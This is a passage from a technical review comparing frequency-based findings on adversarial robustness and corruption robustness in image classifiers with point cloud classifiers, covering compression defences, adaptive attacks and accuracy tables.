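Training on low-frequency noise did not improve robustness to fog, which is a low-frequency corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog, and its accuracy under the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. Two corruptions can therefore have the same spectrum but affect a network very differently. AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image transformations during training, did best overall, even though its developers had tuned it for accuracy on clean images.

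Yin and colleagues also measured PGD perturbations. Those for the ordinary network were spread about evenly across frequencies, while those for the adversarially trained network were more concentrated at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues describe the evenly spread perturbations as high-frequency relative to natural images, but they are not high-frequency relative to random noise.

### Information that people cannot see

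In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) argue that image networks learn from fine patterns that people barely perceive. They show eight CIFAR-10 images that a network classifies correctly from the high frequencies alone and wrongly from the low ones, although to a person the low-frequency version looks almost like the original. They chose these eight, so the examples show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

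Wang and colleagues' networks reached 62% to 77% accuracy on ordinary test images when trained only on low frequencies, depending on the cut-off. Networks trained only on high frequencies reached 9% to 20%, where guessing would give 10%. However, Yin and colleagues' network exceeded 50% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, using only high frequencies that were nearly invisible. Yin and colleagues filtered the test images as well as the training images, while Wang and colleagues tested on complete images, which contained strong low frequencies that were absent from the training images. High frequencies can therefore contain a lot of usable information that a network fails to use when low frequencies are also present.

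Wang and colleagues also describe a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If removing the high frequencies from an image changes a network's prediction, the network cannot be both correct on the original image and robust to perturbations as large as the part removed. The argument also holds for point clouds, but it has little bearing on small attacks, because removing the high frequencies moves a shape's points far more than an attack needs to.

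Finally, they made an image network less sensitive to high frequencies by smoothing the weights in its first layer. With the strongest smoothing, accuracy under PGD with perturbations capped at 0.03 rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training gave 40.3% accuracy under the same attack.

### Differences between datasets

Most of these experiments used CIFAR-10. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) repeated the analysis on ImageNet and its reduced version, TinyImageNet, and found a different pattern. Maiya et al. computed the gradient of the network's highest score with respect to the perturbation and applied the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to it, which describes an image as a sum of cosine patterns. This is close to the measurement proposed earlier for point clouds, the energy of UᵀG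 in each band.

On CIFAR-10, the gradient had more energy at high frequencies before adversarial training and more at low frequencies afterwards. On the other two datasets, it was already concentrated at low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated it further. The pattern was the same with a second network design, with resized images and with attacks under an l2 limit. The plots use histogram equalisation, which stretches small differences to fill the colour scale, so they show which frequencies have more energy but not how much more. The difference on CIFAR-10 may therefore be slight, which would be consistent with the even spread that Yin and colleagues reported.

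In another experiment, Maiya and colleagues removed 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies during training and tested on normal images. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet.

Maiya and colleagues also limited adversarial training to one band at a time, much as Frequency Adversarial Training (FAT) later did for point clouds. Each network resisted attacks in the band it had trained on, including the lowest. This seems to contradict the fog experiment, but Yin and colleagues trained on random noise and tested on a corruption, while Maiya and colleagues trained and tested on attacks. When they gave low frequencies more weight in the training perturbations, robustness on ImageNet and TinyImageNet generally rose and clean accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then dropped steeply. The best balance between bands thus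 depends on the data, so FAT's limits of 0.3 and 0.5 may not suit every collection of shapes.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that the spectrum of a perturbation depends on both the dataset and the frequencies the network favours. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites several studies in which adversarial training left image networks more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations.

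### Compression as a defence

JPEG compression is the closest image counterpart to a low-pass filter on a point cloud. It divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, applies the DCT to each block and rounds the coefficients, most coarsely at high frequencies. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, tested JPEG compression on ImageNet against a one-step gradient attack. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, it lowered accuracy from 58% to 23%, and compression restored it to 48%. When the limit was 10/255, compression raised accuracy only from 9% to 17%.

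As a control, they took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, rearranged them at random over the image and added them back. Accuracy fell from 23% to 7%, so JPEG's benefit did not come from simply disturbing the attack. A similar control would help explain how PWaveP restores accuracy while leaving most of the distortion in place. Its displacements could be shuffled among the points to test whether accuracy still recovers.

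*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) found that heavier JPEG compression removed more of the attack's effect up to a point, after which errors increased again, possibly because JPEG itself distorts the image. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues tested JPEG alongside other image transformations. Their best defence, which was not JPEG, stopped 90% of strong black-box attacks, and they credited its randomness and lack of a usable gradient.

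These successes did not hold up against adaptive attacks. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that Shin and Song constructed adversarial images that still worked after JPEG compression. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reduced the accuracy of a classifier using Guo and colleagues' defence to 0%. In the same study, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the change to each pixel value was capped at 0.031.

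More recently, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested JPEG and several neural compression methods in *Keep It Real*. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet under ten-step attacks with perturbations capped at 4/255. CRDR, one of the neural methods, has an adjustable realism setting. At high realism, it replaces detail lost in compression with plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves.

| Compression method | No attack | Attack on the classifier alone | Strongest attack on the whole system |
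|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 1.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 34.5% |

With JPEG as the defence, accuracy is almost as high as with no attack until the attacker takes JPEG into account. Results for Hyperprior, another learned method, show why testing a defence with one adaptive attack is not enough. PGD using Hyperprior's true gradients left accuracy at 78.8%. Replacing those gradients with random numbers worked about as well, so the gradients were useless to the attacker. An attack using gradients from a separate network trained to imitate Hyperprior reduced accuracy to 1.0%.

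Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes an attack harder for reasons other than gradient masking. High realism kept its advantage under longer attacks, but accuracy was much lower. In a 400-step attack on 5,000 images, accuracy was 19.2% at high realism and 7.7% at low realism. Part of the gap comes from the low-realism version's poorer clean accuracy. Adding CRDR to classifiers that were already robust made them worse in every case tested. Among point cloud defences, PointDP is the most similar to a realistic compressor because it also rebuilds a plausible object. A low-pass filter adds no detail, so JPEG is a better guide to how it might perform.

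### What carries over to point clouds

Gradient attacks carry over from images to point clouds with almost no change, because PGD and the Carlini-Wagner method need only a list of numbers and a gradient. The frequency-restricted versions are also similar. For images, Maiya and colleagues set the gradient's coefficients outside a chosen frequency band to zero. PGD's gradient would be restricted in the same way if a fixed low-pass filter preceded a point cloud classifier. When they cap the change to each pixel, some of the perturbation's energy leaks into other frequencies, as also happens when AOF clips coordinates.

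The case for adaptive tests also applies to point clouds, since it depends on how the defence is tested and not on the kind of input. DUP-Net collapsed much as JPEG compression did once the attack included the whole defence. LPF-Defense and PWaveP have so far been tested only against the kind of attack in the table's middle column.

Adversarial training can also be applied to point clouds, but its results look weaker there than on images. Black-box attacks reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained point cloud networks to about 10%. This figure cannot be fairly compared with the 47% on CIFAR-10, because no one has established how far a point must move to match a given change in a pixel's brightness.

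Training with varied transformations improves robustness to corruptions on both images and point clouds. On images, AutoAugment had an mCE of 0.64, far better than the 1.08 for adversarial training. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) also singles out AugMix, another mixture of transformations, for its robustness to corruptions. On point clouds, WOLFMix lowered GDANet's error far more than FAT did.

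### What does not carry over directly

The DCT is a graph Fourier transform (GFT) on a grid in which all neighbouring pixels are linked with equal weight. For a row of three pixels, its patterns are u₁, u₂ and u₃ from the three-point example in the first section. An attack that changes brightness does not change this grid, so every image of a given size has the same patterns before and after the attack. In a point cloud, the coordinates are the signal and also determine the links, so each object has its own patterns and an attack can change them.

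Yin and colleagues added the same pattern to every image. This test has no exact GFT equivalent, because the 500th pattern of a chair and that of a lamp may be unrelated. Spherical harmonics have fixed patterns, so they would allow a closer version of the test, but only for changes in radius.

An image keeps the same pixel positions under every corruption in CIFAR-10-C, so the difference C(X) − X is always defined. If a scanner misses some points or adds stray ones, the original and corrupted clouds have different sizes, and subtracting them requires a rule for pairing points. Four of the seven corruptions in ModelNet-C add or remove points, so their spectra depend on the pairing rule as well as on the corruption. Point clouds also have no inherent order, so two points can be swapped without changing the cloud, unlike two different pixels in an image.

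Making a pixel brighter doesn't change its position or neighbours, but moving a point can bend the surface, alter the spacing of the points and change which neighbours DGCNN uses. Another difference is that high frequencies in photographs include texture, which point clouds with only coordinates lack, so a point cloud network may have less fine detail to exploit.

The existing evidence does not settle whether a point cloud network can classify objects from their high frequencies alone. Liu, Hu and Li found no usable shape in an airplane rebuilt from its middle or high frequencies. However, the photographs that Yin and colleagues filtered were also unrecognisable to people, and networks still classified more than half of them correctly. Training a point cloud network on only the high-frequency parts of objects would test this.

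A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, the same as a cloud of 1,024 points with three coordinates each. The usual cap on an image perturbation, 8/255, is about 3% of the brightness range and hard to see. The same share of a coordinate range from −1 to 1 is 0.063, which is more than the typical gap between neighbouring points, so a change of that size could leave a scanned surface visibly rough. Image researchers also vary the cap, and Maiya and colleagues used 4/255 for the two larger datasets, but they all measure it on the same brightness scale.

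ModelNet40 has about 246 training shapes per category, compared with 5,000 images per category in CIFAR-10. With only 2,468 test shapes, small differences in accuracy are also hard to measure. An accuracy of 75% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.7 percentage points, compared with ±0.4 on the 50,000 ImageNet images that Räber and colleagues used. The lack of variety may be a bigger problem. Image researchers drew general conclusions from CIFAR-10 that did not hold on ImageNet. Most spectral measurements on point clouds come from ModelNet40's clean CAD models, and real scans could give different results.

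### Testing the trade-off on point clouds

Miao and colleagues' results can be used to check whether the trade-off between bands also appears in 3D. Jitter corresponds to image noise, while rotation and scaling, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies, stand in for fog and contrast. Coordinate adversarial training matches Yin and colleagues' experiment more closely than FAT does, because FAT also trains on low-frequency examples. The figures below are changes in accuracy from ordinary training, in percentage points, converted from the published error ratios. The first figure is for coordinate adversarial training and the second for FAT.

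| Network | Clean | Jitter | Rotation | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGCNN | −0.1 / −0.1 | +13.2 / +17.3 | −0.4 / +2.2 | −0.4 / +0.1 |
| PointNet | −0.3 / −0.5 | +2.5 / +8.6 | +1.1 / +7.5 | −0.2 / −3.2 |
| PCT | −1.1 / −1.0 | +15.2 / +16.6 | 0.0 / +0.7 | −1.9 / −2.0 |
| GDANet | −0.8 / −0.6 | +10.5 / +13.6 | −2.8 / −4.0 | −1.9 / −0.9 |

The gains under jitter match the image results well, but the losses at low frequencies mostly do not. They are all much smaller than the 17 points that adversarial training lost on images under fog. Coordinate adversarial training lowers accuracy under scaling on all four networks, as the image results suggest, but by no more than two points, and much of that loss also appears on clean shapes. Under rotation, two networks get worse, one stays the same and one improves.

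FAT fits the pattern even less well. With FAT, PointNet gains 7.5 points under rotation but loses 3.2 under scaling. These two corruptions have nearly the same spectrum, so frequency alone cannot explain the opposite effects. The fog experiment had already shown this limit on images, and *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) describes robustness to low-frequency corruptions as less straightforward to achieve than robustness to high-frequency ones.

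DUP-Net is roughly comparable to the low-pass filter in Yin and colleagues' table, which lowered an image network's accuracy by 8 points under fog and 13 under contrast changes, compared with 4 on clean images. In Miao and colleagues' tests, DUP-Net lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.0 points under rotation and 1.6 to 3.6 under scaling. It also lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.1 points on clean shapes, so little of the loss is specific to low frequencies.

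The comparison with images is only an analogy for corruptions that add or remove points. Coordinate adversarial training lowers accuracy on all four networks when points are missing from one area, though barely on PointNet, and raises it on all four when one area has extra points. This is a trade-off between corruptions, but we can't clearly call one high-frequency and the other low-frequency, because there is no natural way to subtract one point cloud from another.
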